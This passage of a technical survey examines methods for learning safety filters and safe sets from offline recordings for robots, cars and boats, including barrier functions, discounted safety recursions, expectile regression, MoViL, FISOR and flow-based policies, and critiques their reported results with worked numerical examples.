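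| Hopper | Reward | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

In three of these cases, a learned filter made the robot less safe than no filter. The conservative filter improved the average for both robots, but Swimmer's cost of 0.59 means it still exceeded its speed limit in about 12 time steps per episode. With one of the five controllers, both robots stayed above the permitted cost.

The results also somewhat overstate the method's performance. Tabbara and Sibai chose the best weight and temperature for each of three trained models, as well as the best training checkpoints. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not find these by testing filters on the robot. Tabbara and Sibai made similar choices for the in-distribution barrier, so the comparison between the two barriers is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

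To see what the penalty does, they held some trajectories out of training and compared the average h after recorded and random controls. The two averages were almost the same with the standard losses, but with the penalty the average was clearly lower after random controls, and the gap grew with w. The network had learned to distinguish the behaviour policy's controls from random ones in trajectories it had not seen.

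### Predictions outside the model's data

Both remedies evaluate a learned model on controls that may be missing from its training data. Tabbara and Sibai assume the model is accurate on the training distribution and report that this assumption held in their experiments. But the penalty is most useful for controls outside that distribution.

Because the dynamics are control-affine, accurate estimates of f(x) and g(x) at a state are enough to predict the effect of any control there. The data must contain different controls at similar states, because otherwise the model cannot separate the effect of the control, g(x)u, from the drift, f(x).

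Random recorded controls provide this variety. Predicting only one step ahead also limits the error, but h then receives no direct penalty at states two or more steps from the data. Castañeda and colleagues suggest that future versions should include the uncertainty of the predictions. Yu and colleagues already treat a predicted state as less trustworthy if it does not resemble the labelled data.

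### When the recorded controls were already random

Random controls make the predictions accurate, but they also make it harder to tell which controls are unfamiliar. If the example car's steering rates are uniform between −1 and 1, a perfect behaviour-cloning model assigns every rate a density of 0.5. With a threshold below 0.5, no control counts as unlikely, so the in-distribution method produces no unsafe examples, and a constant positive function makes the losses zero. With a threshold above 0.5, every imagined next state becomes an unsafe example, including those close to recorded safe states.

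Tabbara and Sibai tested this second extreme on their own data by marking the results of all random controls as unsafe. The average cost rose from 1.49 to between 6.6 and 6.9 for Swimmer and from 0.74 to between 1.0 and 1.9 for Hopper, depending on the size of the network.

Castañeda and colleagues nevertheless succeeded with random commands in their room simulation, probably because they discarded trajectories with collisions. Their robot's commands set its velocity directly, so a single command could cause a collision when the robot was next to the obstacle. Such commands never appear in the remaining data, so the behaviour-cloning model can learn that they are unlikely.

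Discarding collisions would help the example car much less, because each command lasts only 0.01 seconds and changes the heading by at most 0.01 radians. Suppose the car is one second away from just grazing the obstacle, so that random steering makes it miss about half the time. One command at the full rate towards the obstacle shifts the car's path at the obstacle by 0.006 units, while the later random commands shift it by a standard deviation of 0.02 units. The command therefore lowers the chance of a miss from 50% to about 38%, which makes it only about a quarter rarer than average in the remaining data. A threshold would have to detect this small difference, even though this state was chosen to make the difference large. Holding each command for longer would increase it.

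The conservative penalty is also much less useful when the recorded controls are uniformly random. The imagined controls then have the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the next states they lead to are no less familiar than the recorded next states. For the example car, the headings in these two sets of states differ by at most 0.02 radians. The test on held-back trajectories would show no gap.

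The remaining effect of the penalty is a general downward push on h, with a total weight of w per safe state. The sign term for safe states pushes h up with a weight of 1 in Tabbara and Sibai's settings. If we ignore the other terms, h stays at its margin on the safe states when w is below 1, so the penalty would do little. When w is above 1, the penalty would push h down even on those states and erase the safe set. The resemblance test of Yu and colleagues avoids this problem because it is applied to states instead of controls.

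### The edge of the data as a second obstacle

Lowering h at unfamiliar states also makes the safe set smaller. Tabbara and Sibai found that a larger w lowers h after recorded controls as well as random ones, and that values above 1 can make the filter so cautious that the robot earns little reward. They recommend tuning w, typically between 0.5 and 1.

They argue for lowering h gently instead of treating imagined states as failures. To test this, they replaced the soft maximum with the standard loss for unsafe states. With a weight of 0.5, the average cost was 1.33 for Swimmer and 0.37 for Hopper, compared with 0.59 and 0.31 for the soft maximum. With a weight of 1, it rose to 2.44 and 0.91. They suggest this is probably because the standard loss penalises unfamiliar states as heavily as dangerous ones. They add that more tests are needed to establish whether either version is consistently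 better.

Shrinking a safe set can make it impossible to stay inside, so a smaller set is not necessarily more cautious. Suppose the example car's recordings all stop at the edge of the box, and training makes h negative outside. The edge then acts like a wall. The car needs 0.6 units to turn parallel to a wall, so it cannot stay in the box if it is heading straight for an edge less than 0.6 units away. Many recorded states are like this and are labelled safe. A barrier that is positive at these states and negative outside the box violates the barrier condition for the same reason as one that is positive just in front of the obstacle. Near the edge, the filter may find no control that satisfies the condition, even though there is no danger ahead.

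Unlike simpler methods for staying close to the data, Castañeda and colleagues' method has a derivative term, which partly addresses this by favouring barriers that let the system remain inside the safe set. But the sign term still requires h to be positive at every recorded state, including those from which the car cannot avoid leaving the box. Their robot in the room did not have this problem, because it could stop.

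## Working out safety backwards from single transitions

A barrier trained on labels is only as accurate as those labels, and the states just before a collision are the hardest to label. Another group of methods computes these labels from the margin function ℓ and the recorded transitions, working backwards from the obstacle. A state is doomed if every control leads either into the obstacle or to a state already known to be doomed.

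### The safety recursion

The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will have from x onwards if it uses the best possible controls. When the example car heads straight for the obstacle's centre from a distance of 0.8, a full turn takes it past the edge with 0.2 to spare, so V is 0.2. From 0.4, even a full turn would take it 0.08 into the obstacle, so V is −0.08. The viability kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero.

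The smallest margin occurs either now or later, so V satisfies

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(x⁺)}.

*CrossSafe* (2026) states the recursion in this form and gives the policy it implies, which always picks the control with the highest next value. V never falls under this policy, so an exact solution is also a discrete-time CBF, and its safe set is the whole viability kernel.

The recursion needs only single transitions, so it can join pieces of different recordings. Suppose one recording passes through states a, b and c and then hits the obstacle. Another starts elsewhere, also passes through b, and then turns away through state e. The margins at a and b are 0.5 and 0.3. The value of c is −0.1 because of the collision, and the value of e is 0.2. The value of b is also 0.2, because the better of these two values is below the margin at b. The value of a is then 0.2 as well, so a is safe,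 although the only recording that contains it ends in a crash.

Two recordings of a car almost never pass through the same state, so a neural network has to carry values over between similar states. If it does this well, it can find the hardest head-on escape from the example car's data. This escape is a 41-degree turn that takes 72 steps. No recording contains the whole turn, but each step resembles a recorded transition in which the car already had about the right position and heading.

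This takes many updates because each one moves information about the obstacle back by only one step, so reaching the furthest doomed state takes 72 updates. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Reachability* that errors spread backwards in the same way, since each new value builds on an earlier estimate. They instead train on the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, which averages about 100 before they cap the length. On humanoid robots, this located the edge of the safe set more accurately than single-step updates did.

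Their longer targets describe the policy that made the recordings, which is what they wanted to assess. With random steering, a 100-step target would mostly show where a nearly straight path leads. A learner can replace the bad controls in a recording with better ones only if it uses short steps.

### Discounting and what it does to the boundary

The recursion has more than one solution. The example car's margin is never below −0.2, so a function that equals −0.2 everywhere satisfies the equation, although it marks every state as unsafe. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version that avoids this problem:

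V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(x⁺)},

where γ is slightly below 1. If two candidate functions differ by at most 0.1 anywhere, one update with γ = 0.99 reduces the difference to at most 0.099. Repeated updates therefore lead to a single solution from any starting point. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If it ends, only the present margin counts.

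The discounted solution is never below the true safety value, because discounting replaces part of the minimum with ℓ(x), which is at least as large. It can therefore be positive at a state from which failure is unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues prove that their discounted method for systems that must also reach a goal is always conservative, and note that the safety-only version lacks this guarantee.

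For the example car, the error can be large. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.01 seconds, an episode lasts one second on average, not much longer than the hardest escape. Suppose the car starts 0.5 from the centre and heads straight for it. Its best path cuts 0.019 into the obstacle after 0.69 seconds, but the discounted value is about +0.06 because the larger margins before the collision also count. On a head-on approach, the car can no longer escape once it is within 0.53 of the centre, but the discounted value becomes negative only within about 0.43. With γ = 0.999, it becomes negative within 0.52. Many methods therefore raise γ towards 1 during training.

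El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the shift by using a different kind of discounting that Choi and colleagues had introduced. This method multiplies the margin at time t by e^(−λt), where λ is a positive constant. The factor cannot change the margin's sign, so the boundary stays in the right place. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that repeated updates still converge to a single solution.

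However, the factor shrinks distant margins towards zero. With no time limit, a state from which the system can stay safe forever has a value of exactly zero, so a network with even a tiny negative error would classify it as unsafe. Wang and Zhang similarly argue that the values become too small for a network to classify states reliably.

### Why the maximum over controls is risky

Each transition shows the result of one control, but the recursion takes a maximum over all controls. A learner could estimate the next value for controls not tried at a given state, but the maximum then tends to select the estimate with the largest positive error.

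Suppose a state is doomed and all 20 controls lead to a true next value of −0.05. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of the 20 estimates is about +0.006 on average. The doomed state then looks safe, and the recursion passes this error on to the states before it.

The opposite approach is to drop the maximum and use only the recorded controls. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the discounted recursion also has a unique solution for any fixed policy. This solution describes that policy's safety, and the policy's safe set generally covers only part of the viability kernel. For the example car, the policy is random steering, so the unsafe region would again extend from the obstacle back to the edge of the box.

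### Expectile regression

Expectile regression is a compromise between these two approaches. It uses only recorded outcomes but gives the good ones more weight. Ordinary regression minimises the squared error and so estimates the mean outcome. Expectile regression multiplies the squared error by τ when the outcome is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below, with τ between 0.5 and 1. The best estimate m then satisfies

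τ × (average excess above m) = (1 − τ) × (average shortfall below m).

Suppose that at some state, one in ten recorded controls leads to a next value of 0.2 and the rest lead to −0.1. The state is safe because a good control exists, but ordinary regression would estimate the mean, −0.07, and classify the state as unsafe. Expectile regression gives 0.05 with τ = 0.9 and 0.175 with τ = 0.99, and its estimate approaches the maximum of 0.2 as τ approaches 1.

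This reasoning assumes that the outcomes differ because of the controls. If a gust of wind caused the one good outcome in ten, the estimate would be just as high, even though no driver could rely on the gust.

### V-OCBF

Tayal and colleagues published V-OCBF, short for value-guided offline control barrier functions, in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The method trains three networks on the recorded transitions:

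1. The first estimates a safety value from the discounted recursion, without the maximum, so it describes the behaviour policy.
2. The second is the barrier candidate B, which expectile regression fits to the upper range of the first network's values.
3. The third models the dynamics in control-affine form. It plays no part in training the barrier, and the safety filter uses it only to calculate how each control would change B.

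Tayal and colleagues' formula for the second step compares the two networks at the same state. As printed, it doesn't depend on the control, so a sufficiently flexible second network would match the first for any τ. Their algorithm listing does gather the recorded controls for each state, so the program probably compares outcomes after different controls. But practically every state in the example car's data occurs only once, with a single control, so even this comparison has to rely on similar states.

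In the main test, each barrier filtered the commands of a behaviour-cloning policy, which imitates the recorded controls. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision, over 500 episodes for each of five training runs. The last column shows the share of the whole state space from which each method kept the car safe. FISOR is an offline RL method that uses a similar recursion to learn which states are safe, then trains a policy instead of a filter.

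| Method | Safe episodes | Safe share of state space |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no filter | 48.92% | 42.51% |
| Barrier from expert demonstrations | 92.48% | 81.92% |
| In-distribution barrier | 92.87% | 83.32% |
| Conservative barrier | 93.56% | 90.94% |
| FISOR | 95.78% | 90.14% |
| V-OCBF | 98.28% | 92.57% |

The escape condition implies that the viability kernel fills about 95% of the box, so V-OCBF's result in the last column is close to the best possible.

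The safety rates for cloning are surprisingly low. A clone of random steering would drive almost straight and hit the obstacle from only about 10% of the box. Either the clone learned from other data or the tests did not use uniform starts in the box. The best result also suggests that the starts or some other part of the tests differed. V-OCBF, with the true equations of motion in its filter, was safe in 99.52% of episodes, but even a perfect controller would crash from about 2% of states drawn uniformly outside the obstacle. The comparison between methods is still informative if all of them faced the same starts.

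V-OCBF was also the safest method in a simulated river, where a current can push a boat into obstacles. It kept the boat safe in 97.56% of episodes, compared with 88.43% for the next best method.

### Which expectile produced the headline result

Tayal and colleagues say they used τ = 0.9 for their main results, but their comparison of expectiles lists 97.72% safe episodes for τ = 0.9 and 98.28%, the headline figure, for τ = 0.99. Either the stated τ or the comparison must be wrong. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, and both figures are well above those of the earlier barriers, so the ranking is the same either way.

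They also plotted the barrier for six values of τ between 0.5 and 0.99, and the unsafe region shrank as τ rose. For the example car, we can calculate how much it would shrink if the networks fitted perfectly.

In one step of 0.01 seconds, the best and worst steering rates lead to headings that differ by only 0.02 radians. The next value changes almost linearly over such a small range. With uniform steering, the expectile therefore corresponds to one particular steering rate:

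(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r = √((1 − τ)/τ).

For τ = 0.9 this is 0.5, so the barrier describes a car that can steer only half as hard as the real one. The table shows the resulting distance from which the car can still escape on a head-on approach. The last column adds discounting with γ = 0.99, the value Tayal and colleagues list, and assumes that the margin keeps decreasing inside the obstacle.

| τ | Steering limit implied | Escape distance, no discounting | Escape distance, γ = 0.99 |
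|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | no escape | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| True maximum | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The expectile makes the barrier too cautious, while discounting makes it too optimistic. With these settings, discounting has the larger effect for τ = 0.9 and above, so B would be positive at some doomed states.

The filter can still prevent most crashes because it intervenes before B reaches zero. Tayal and colleagues set α(B) = B. With a perfectly fitted barrier that uses the true maximum and γ = 0.99, this condition would require the full turn from about 0.76 on a head-on approach, well before the point of no return. The safety rate can therefore be high even when the boundary is in the wrong place. A car that started at 0.5 would crash, although B would mark its starting state as safe.

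### What the expectile can detect in 0.01 seconds

Real networks do not fit perfectly, and the expectile relies on a weak signal. On the boundary of the viability kernel, V changes by at most 0.4 per radian of heading, so a heading difference of 0.02 radians changes the next value by at most 0.008.

Moving the car by 0.008 units can change V just as much. If the dataset has 240,000 transitions spread evenly over the box, an average of 0.08 transitions lie within 0.008 units and 0.02 radians of a given state, so the network cannot compare good and bad steering at nearly the same state. It has to fit the general shape of V to within a few thousandths and then learn the effect of steering from what remains.

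If the fitting errors are larger than that, a high expectile mostly selects states where the first network's output is too high. B would then rise for reasons unrelated to steering, and the unsafe region would also shrink as τ increases. The plots therefore do not show that the method has found the escape turn.

Longer transitions would make the signal stronger. If the car held each command for 0.1 seconds and the dataset stored one transition per command, the next headings would differ by up to 0.2 radians and the next values by up to 0.08. The recursion would also need only about seven updates to cover the hardest escape.

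### Learned and true dynamics

Because the example car's equations are known, Tayal and colleagues could measure how much the learned dynamics model affects the result. Replacing it with the true equations in the filter reduced the share of episodes with a crash from 1.72% to 0.48%. The learned model therefore seems to cause most of the crashes that the filter fails to prevent, although results vary by about half a percentage point between runs.

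Less accurate models made the filter slightly worse. When the model's average error rose from 0.015 to 0.029, the safety rate fell to 97.03%, and at an error of 0.045 it fell to 96.32%.

Training the barrier with the learned model did more harm, reducing the rate to 94.64%. Tayal and colleagues suggest that the model had to predict the effects of controls outside the data. This explanation fits poorly if the data came from uniform steering, which includes every admissible steering rate. Taking the maximum may instead have selected errors in the predictions, which can easily be larger than a real difference of 0.008.

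Tayal and colleagues prove that the recursion keeps the system safe from one step to the next, but only in an ideal setting without learning errors. The trained barrier is therefore only a candidate certificate.

### Shrinking the safe set one step at a time

Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), which Wang and Zhang published in November 2026, avoids discounting by learning a series of sets instead of a single value. It starts with K₀, the set of all states outside the failure set. Each later set keeps only the states from which some control leads back into the set before it:

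Kₖ₊₁ = {x in Kₖ : some control u leads to a state x⁺ in Kₖ}.

Kₖ therefore contains the states from which the system can stay safe for at least k more steps. The sets never grow as k increases, and Wang and Zhang prove that the states in all of them form exactly the viability kernel if K₀ is closed, the set of controls is closed and bounded, and the dynamics are continuous. Starting from the largest possible set rules out false solutions, such as the one that marks every state as unsafe.

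To learn these sets from recordings, MoViL trains a new classifier for each k. A transition counts as a success if it has no violation and ends in the previous set. Let p(x) be the probability that a control from the behaviour policy succeeds at x. A state x belongs in the next set if any control succeeds there, which in practice means p(x) must be clearly above zero. Training weights successes by 0.995 and failures by 0.005, as in expectile regression. A calibration step then converts the classifier's output back into an estimate of p(x), and MoViL keeps the state if this estimate is at least 0.1.

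If steering rates are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, 10% of them are above 0.8. A state that needs steering harder than 0.8 would fall below the threshold of 0.1, so the learned set would describe a car with weaker steering. Wang and Zhang's data also includes steering at the limits. If half of all commands were at a limit, split evenly between left and right, a full left turn would make up a quarter of the data, and MoViL could keep states that need it.

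A wrongly removed state cannot return, and the states that depend on it may be removed too. MoViL therefore protects witnesses, which are recorded stretches without a violation. If a recording stays safe for at least k steps after a state, MoViL keeps that state in the kth set whatever the classifier predicts.

### When the learned sets are guaranteed to be right

Wang and Zhang give conditions under which MoViL recovers a given set C of safe states from the data. The dynamics must be deterministic and meet the conditions for convergence, and two further conditions must hold:

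- **Support.** At every state in C, a control from the behaviour policy keeps the system in C with probability at least α.
- **Accuracy.** At every state in the previous learned set, the classifier's estimate of the success probability is at most ε₊ too high and at most ε₋ too low. This must hold for each classifier in the series.

If the threshold is above ε₊ and no higher than α − ε₋, every learned set contains C and lies within the corresponding true set Kₖ. The states that remain after all the steps therefore include C and no doomed states.

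The proof goes through the sets in order. At a state in C, the success probability is at least α, so the estimate is at least α − ε₋ and the state stays in the set. At a state where failure is unavoidable within k steps, no control leads into the previous set. The true success probability is therefore zero, so the estimate is at most ε₊ and the state is removed. With a threshold of 0.1 and α = 0.15, for example, the estimates can be too low by up to 0.05 and too high by anything less than 0.1.

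Random steering can satisfy the support condition, but not for the whole viability kernel. On parts of the kernel's boundary, only the full turn keeps the car safe, and a uniform draw hits that exact rate with probability zero. The condition does hold for a smaller set, the states from which a car limited to steering rates of 0.7 could escape. On the boundary of this set, rates between 0.7 and 1 keep the real car inside, and they make up 15% of uniform draws, so α is about 0.15. For the example car, the head-on escape distance is 0.62 for this set, compared with 0.53 for the full kernel. The guarantee therefore excludes some safe states, but random data can support it without containing a complete escape.

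### How accurate the learned sets were

Wang and Zhang tested MoViL on their own car, which uses steps of 0.1 seconds, and compared the result with a numerical solution on a fine grid. They classified 60,000 test states, half drawn from a ring around the obstacle. The overlap in the table is the number of states that both the method and the grid solution classify as safe, divided by the number that at least one classifies as safe. FVI is the method of El-Hajj and colleagues, which used the true equations of motion.

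| Method | Overlap | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The overlap levelled off after about ten steps. This agrees with the geometry, since the hardest head-on escape for this car takes 0.98 seconds.

MoViL matches the grid solution more closely than FISOR does, but the two methods make different kinds of error. FISOR classified no unsafe state as safe, but it classified about one safe state in 18 as unsafe. That may be preferable for a safety filter. The more likely cause of FISOR's caution is that its expectile falls short of the value under the best control. Wang and Zhang instead attribute the caution to discounting, which they say shifts the zero level away from the boundary of the safe set. But discounting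 of the kind that Fisac and colleagues introduced can only raise the safety value, which would make FISOR less cautious.

The rates in the table imply that only about a tenth of the test states were unsafe, so 0.42% corresponds to roughly 20 or 25 states. Some of the unsafe states were probably inside the obstacle, where the right answer is obvious. The error rate may therefore be higher for the states that matter, the doomed ones outside the obstacle.

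Wang and Zhang also used MoViL to check a policy's actions in 17 benchmark tasks with simulated robots and road traffic. The checked policy stayed within the cost limit in every task, with average costs of 3% to 4% of the limit. In the eight robot tasks, removing the protection for witnesses increased the cost and lowered the reward.

### The untested condition

The accuracy condition is the weak point in applying the theorem to a trained network. It requires the error to stay within a limit at every state in the current set, including states that no recording visited. Wang and Zhang assume this limit holds rather than deriving it from the amount of data or the size of the network. Their calibration step shifts the estimates by the same offset at every state, so it can remove an overall bias but not a local error.

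A local error can spread to the states that lead into it. Suppose a classifier estimates a success probability of 0.15 for a small patch of doomed states, where the true probability is zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the patch stays in the set. In the next round, every transition into the patch counts as a success, so the states that lead there may stay too, even if the next classifier fits its labels perfectly. Later rounds can still remove the patch, but only if their classifiers do not repeat the error.

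The measured results do not support the assumption either. If the condition had held throughout, the final sets would have contained no doomed states after about ten steps, yet the test found some. This does not quite disprove the assumption, because the grid solution has small errors and the test used only the last classifier, which might accept states that earlier ones had removed. Even a perfect score would not have proved the assumption, because a random sample of 60,000 states would miss a patch filling a millionth of the tested region about 94% of the time.

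## From a learned barrier to a deployed policy

A learned barrier or safe set can rule out some controls, but a policy must choose among the rest. In the offline setting, that policy has to be learned from the same recordings. Engineers can train it to imitate the recorded controls and correct the resulting policy's outputs with a safety filter, use offline RL to maximise reward under a limit on average cost, or train it only on controls that are safe according to a learned safety value.

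### Cloning random controls

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the recorded control from the state. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the mean of the controls recorded at that state. If the steering was uniformly random between −1 and 1, this mean is zero everywhere, so the clone drives straight ahead. A clone that samples from the recorded distribution steers at random and also drives nearly straight. Neither clone has a goal or reacts to the obstacle, so avoiding it depends entirely on the filter.

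Discarding the recordings with collisions barely changes this. Even when the car is one second from grazing the obstacle, the mean steering rate in the remaining recordings is only about 0.08, directed away from the obstacle.

Wang and Zhang clone more selectively. From the trajectories with a total cost of at most 10, they keep the 20% with the highest return and fit a Gaussian policy, which predicts a mean control and a spread. At deployment, a second network estimates the probability that the mean control leads into the learned safe set without a violation. If the estimate is at least 0.99, the system uses that control. Otherwise, it compares the mean control with nine random variations of it and uses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

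On eight simulated robot tasks, the clone without the check earned the most reward, but its cost came close to the limit. Always choosing the lowest-cost candidate gave less reward and a higher cost than the full method.

However, the fallback control doesn't have to pass the check, and the candidates may not include the control the system needs. For a clone of uniform steering, the spread would be 0.58, and each variation would have a 4% chance of being a full left turn. Since Wang and Zhang draw the variations once and reuse them at every step, a full left turn would be available in about one case in three.

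### What a limit on average cost permits

Many offline RL methods assign a cost to each violation and maximize expected reward while keeping expected total cost below a limit. As Li, Kim and Herbert note in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026), the limit applies to the expected cost of an episode, not to the cost at every state. Suppose each time step in violation costs 1 and the limit is 10. A policy that spends nine steps of every episode in violation meets the limit. So does a policy that has no violations in 91 episodes out of 100 and spends 100 steps in violation in each of the other nine.

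Such a limit may require very little. If the example car always drives straight ahead, it hits the obstacle from just under 10% of the starting points in the box, so it would meet a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode without ever steering. Some methods also discount future costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision after 500 steps counts only 0.7% as much as an immediate one.

To enforce the limit, these methods often maximise

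expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit),

where the multiplier λ rises while the cost is too high. With λ = 5, a shortcut that adds 3 to the reward and 0.5 to the expected cost is worth taking, because the penalty is only 2.5.

Setting the limit to zero works poorly with learned values. A total cost is never negative, so a safe policy has an expected cost of exactly zero, and a network almost never outputs exactly zero. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by using a learned cost to decide which states were safe. The robot's reward score fell from 0.73 to −0.33 on one task, and its cost rose from 0.55 to 5.12 times the limit on another. A safety value based on the margin function avoids the problem because it is clearly positive at most safe states and clearly negative at most doomed ones.

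### FISOR: learning only from feasible controls

Zheng and colleagues' own method, FISOR, first learns such a safety value with the discounted recursion and expectile regression. Let V(x) be the safety value of a state and Q(x, u) the value after applying control u there, both non-negative when the system can stay safe. FISOR then clones the recorded controls with different weights:

- At a feasible state, where V(x) ≥ 0, a control with Q(x, u) < 0 gets weight zero. Any other control gets the weight exp(α₁A(x, u)), where A is its reward advantage, meaning how much better it is than the state's estimated value.
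- At an infeasible state, the weight is exp(α₂(Q(x, u) − V(x))). Reward plays no role, and the policy tries to make the violation as small as possible.

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a control through several denoising steps. It can represent two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a Gaussian policy trained by behavior cloning would average them and steer into the obstacle. At deployment, FISOR generates 16 candidate controls and uses the one with the highest safety value.

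The table shows average scores on three groups of benchmark tasks, with reward first and cost second. Costs are scaled so that 1 equals the limit, which was 10 per episode for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. BCQ-Lag uses the multiplier described above, and CPQ treats unfamiliar controls as unsafe.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |
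| BCQ-Lag | 0.38 / 11.38 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 |
| CPQ | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| FISOR | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |

FISOR was the only method to stay below the cost limit on all 26 tasks. BCQ-Lag had a higher average cost than plain behavior cloning in all three task groups, although it was designed to respect the limit. Removing FISOR's rule for infeasible states raised the cost on one car task from 0.33 to 5.46.

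FISOR aims for zero violations but did not achieve this on every task. Its score of 0.89 on another car task corresponds to a total cost of about 9 per episode. Its results also vary between studies. On a driving task with easy roads and dense traffic, Zheng and colleagues report a score equivalent to a cost of about 1.3 per episode, while Wang and Zhang measured about 12.6, which exceeded their limit of 10.

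FISOR's rule for feasible states corresponds to the discrete-time barrier condition with γ = 1, the loosest setting. The next state only has to be feasible, so the system may approach the boundary at any speed. For the example car, the choice of steering rate changes the safety value by at most 0.008 in one step, so the rule allows every steering rate until the car is almost at the boundary.

The exponential weights have a related problem. With α₂ = 5, the best steering rate gets only 4% more weight than the worst, and the weighted mean of uniformly random steering is still below 0.01. Raising α₂ to 500 would give the best rate 55 times the weight of the worst, but an error of 0.01 in the value would then change a weight by a factor of 148. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* shows that, in general, the variance of these policy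 updates grows exponentially with the error in the advantage.

Choosing among 16 candidates helps much more. If the safety value ranks them correctly, the highest of 16 uniform steering rates averages 0.88, close to a full turn, compared with an average of zero for a single candidate.

### Safe Flow Q-Learning

*Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) replaces this choice among candidates with a policy that outputs one control directly. The method first trains a flow model to transform noise into controls like those in the data. A second network, the actor, learns to produce similar controls in a single step. It also learns from the gradients of the reward and safety values, which indicate how to change a control to improve it.

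Safe Flow Q-Learning uses a gate to choose the actor's training objective. If the safety value predicts that the actor's control is infeasible, training leaves out reward and pushes the control towards feasibility. Otherwise, training maximises reward. Subtracting a multiple of the predicted violation from the reward would be simpler, but the actor would then learn to choose an unsafe control wherever reward rises faster than the penalty.

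A third term keeps the actor close to the recorded behaviour and applies on both sides of the gate. When the recorded controls were random, this term pulls the actor towards random control, even at states that need a sharp turn. Its weight must therefore be small enough that the safety signal outweighs it.

One of the test problems used data from random controls. In it, a boat moves through a river with two round obstacles. The current carries the boat at a speed of up to 2, and the boat can add a velocity of up to 1 in any direction. The dataset contains 2,500 recordings of 400 steps each, with a new random control every 0.005 seconds. Random control moves the boat sideways by only about 0.05 units over a whole recording, while a constant sideways control would move it 2 units.

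The policy nevertheless had no violations from 500 starting states, and it earned more reward than the comparison methods. FISOR needed 16 candidates to reach a similar safety rate. Safe Flow Q-Learning took longer to train but chose controls 2.5 times as fast. On five simulated robots with speed limits, it had the fewest violations.

The boat is an easier case than the example car because its state has only two variables. The best and worst controls lead to positions 0.01 units apart after one step, and roughly ten recorded transitions start within that distance of a typical state. For the car, the comparable figure was 0.08. The boat's controls also act directly on its velocity, whereas the car's steering must first change its heading.

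### EpiFlow: reward and safety in one value

The best route for reward and the best route for safety may differ, and separate value functions do not show how much reward is available on a safe route. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, address this by adding a target return z to the state. They define

V̂(x, z) = the largest value, over all policies, of min{return − z, smallest discounted margin}.

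V̂ is non-negative exactly when some policy earns at least the target return z and never fails. Suppose one route has a return of 10 but enters the obstacle by 0.1, while another has a return of 7 and clears it by 0.3. For z = 6, the second route gives V̂ = 0.3. For z = 8, the first route is unsafe and the second earns too little, so V̂ is −0.1. The highest achievable target is 7, which a simple search over z can find. The actor then maximises V̂ at the highest z for which the network predicts a non-negative value.

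V̂ satisfies a recursion over single transitions:

V̂(x, z) = min{ℓ(x), γ max over u of V̂(x⁺, (z − r)/γ)},

where r is the reward at x. The ordinary safety value, which ignores z, satisfies the same recursion exactly. A network can therefore fit it without learning anything about reward, and in tests it tended to do so. Tayal and colleagues add a penalty whenever V̂ exceeds either the safety value or the best possible return minus z. When the penalty was weak, the network still overestimated the return available in parts of the river.

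The table shows some of their results, again with reward first and cost second. The limit is 10 per episode for every task.

| Method | Boat | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant | Car pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.65 / 1.89 | 1.06 / 58.50 | 0.72 / 19.80 | 1.00 / 7.40 | 0.24 / 1.37 |
| FISOR | 0.73 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.65 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.24 |
| V-OCBF | 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.43 / 0.00 | −0.04 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
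| EpiFlow | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.06 |

EpiFlow was about as safe as V-OCBF and earned more reward on all five tasks. The boat data again came from uniformly random controls, so random recordings were enough to learn a policy that reaches a goal, not only one that avoids obstacles. All tests started from states described as safe. This matters for the boat because in just under 1% of the river, the current carries it into an obstacle whatever controls are applied.

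Much of EpiFlow's improvement over FISOR on the boat came from how it extracts the policy. Combining FISOR's safety value with EpiFlow's flow policy reduced the cost from 0.86 to 0.13, and replacing FISOR's value with EpiFlow's reduced it to zero. Weighted cloning with EpiFlow's value failed, averaging 18.56 violations per episode. The paper attributes this to the limited range of policies that cloning can represent. Nearly equal weights, as in the car example, could be another reason, since the boat's time steps are even shorter. Tayal and colleagues say that EpiFlow's safety guarantees "remain empirical".

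### How a filter changes the states it meets

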